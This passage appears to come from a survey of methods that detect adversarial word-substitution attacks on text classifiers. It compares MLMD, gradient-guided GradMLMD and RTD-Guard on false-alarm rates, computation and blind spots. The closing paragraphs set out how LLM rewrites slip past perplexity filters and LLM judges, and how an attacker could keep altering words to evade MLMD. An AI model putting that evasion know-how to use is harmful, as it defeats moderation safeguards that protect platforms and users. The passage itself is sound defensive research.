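False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than these accuracies suggest, because half of the test texts were adversarial. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of both normal and altered texts, and only 100 of 10,000 texts are altered. It would catch 95 altered texts but also flag 495 normal ones, so about 84% of its warnings would be false. A website could send flagged texts to human moderators, but automatically deleting them would harm many ordinary users.

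The checks also take a lot of computation. For an IMDB review of average length (215 words), MLMD needs 215 runs of RoBERTa and 645 predictions from the classifier, while BERT-Attack makes 454 queries. The defender would do more work for every review, altered or not, than the attacker does for one attack.

### Checking only the important words

In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation this requires. They analysed which words affected the detector's decision and found that it could ignore at least 70% of the words in a text with almost no loss in performance. This analysis required the full set of predictions, so they needed a faster way to find the important words in a new text.

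Their method, GradMLMD, uses the classifier's gradient. For a word with vector eₜ, the importance is

Iₜ = ‖ ∂L / ∂eₜ ‖

where L is the classifier's loss for the label it has just predicted. A large value means that a small change to the word's vector would strongly affect the loss. One backward pass through the classifier gives the values for all words. GradMLMD then masks and refills only the top 30% and continues in the same way as MLMD.

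For an average IMDB review, this means masking 65 words and making 195 predictions instead of 645. Across 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, most F1 scores stayed within half a percentage point of MLMD's. F1 combines the share of altered texts a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. It fell noticeably in five combinations, for example by 1.1 points for PWWS attacks on an LSTM. The defender needs access to the classifier's parameters, so this method suits developers who run their own model but not people who use someone else's through a website.

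*RTD-Guard* (2026) looks for the replaced tokens. It is named after replaced-token detection, a way of training language models in which a small masked language model fills gaps in normal text and a second network learns to distinguish the original tokens from the replacements. BERT-Attack also gets its candidates from a masked language model, so the approach should suit masked-model attacks. But an attack chooses the candidates that most mislead its target, so its replacements may differ from those in the training data.

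### Attacks that the detectors have not faced

Neither MLMD study includes BERT-Attack, BAE or CLARE. Those attacks could be harder to detect because their replacements are words that a masked language model gives a high probability. When MLMD masks such a word, RoBERTa may predict it again, but it also predicts two other words, and one of them may return the classifier to its original label.

A detector that looks for rare words would probably have more trouble with BERT-Attack. FGWS, one of the methods in the comparison, replaces rare words with more common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's output changes. It correctly judged 87.8% of the news texts in the test with TextFooler and BERT. But TextFooler's replacements tend to be rare words, while Hauser and colleagues found that many of BERT-Attack's are common ones, which would not stand out.

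The MLMD studies also use only English, and the method would need some changes for Chinese. If a detector masked one character of a two-character replacement, a character-based model would often restore it from the other character, leaving the altered word and the label unchanged. Masking whole words should work better against word replacements. Masking single characters may be enough for sound-alikes, since a model given 净 beside a gap is likely to fill in 干 and restore 干净 ("clean").

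Defences also struggle to stop natural-sounding rewrites by a large language model. Sultana and colleagues tested a filter that flags texts with unusually high perplexity. Set to flag at most 1% of normal texts, it missed 91% to 100% of Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites. A large language model asked whether each text was adversarial missed at least 95% of the rewrites and flagged 6% to 31% of normal texts. Paraphrasing every text before classification restored the correct label for 1% to 25% of the rewrites. Some of these failures are to be expected if the rewrites are no longer toxic or false, because there is then little left to detect.

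An attacker who knows about a detector can also design attacks to evade it. Zhang and colleagues argue that evading MLMD would take much more effort, but they did not test this. The attacker could keep changing words after the label changes, until the classifier assigns a high probability to the wrong label. Refilling a single word would then be less likely to restore the original label. But this would alter more of the text, giving human readers more chances to notice.
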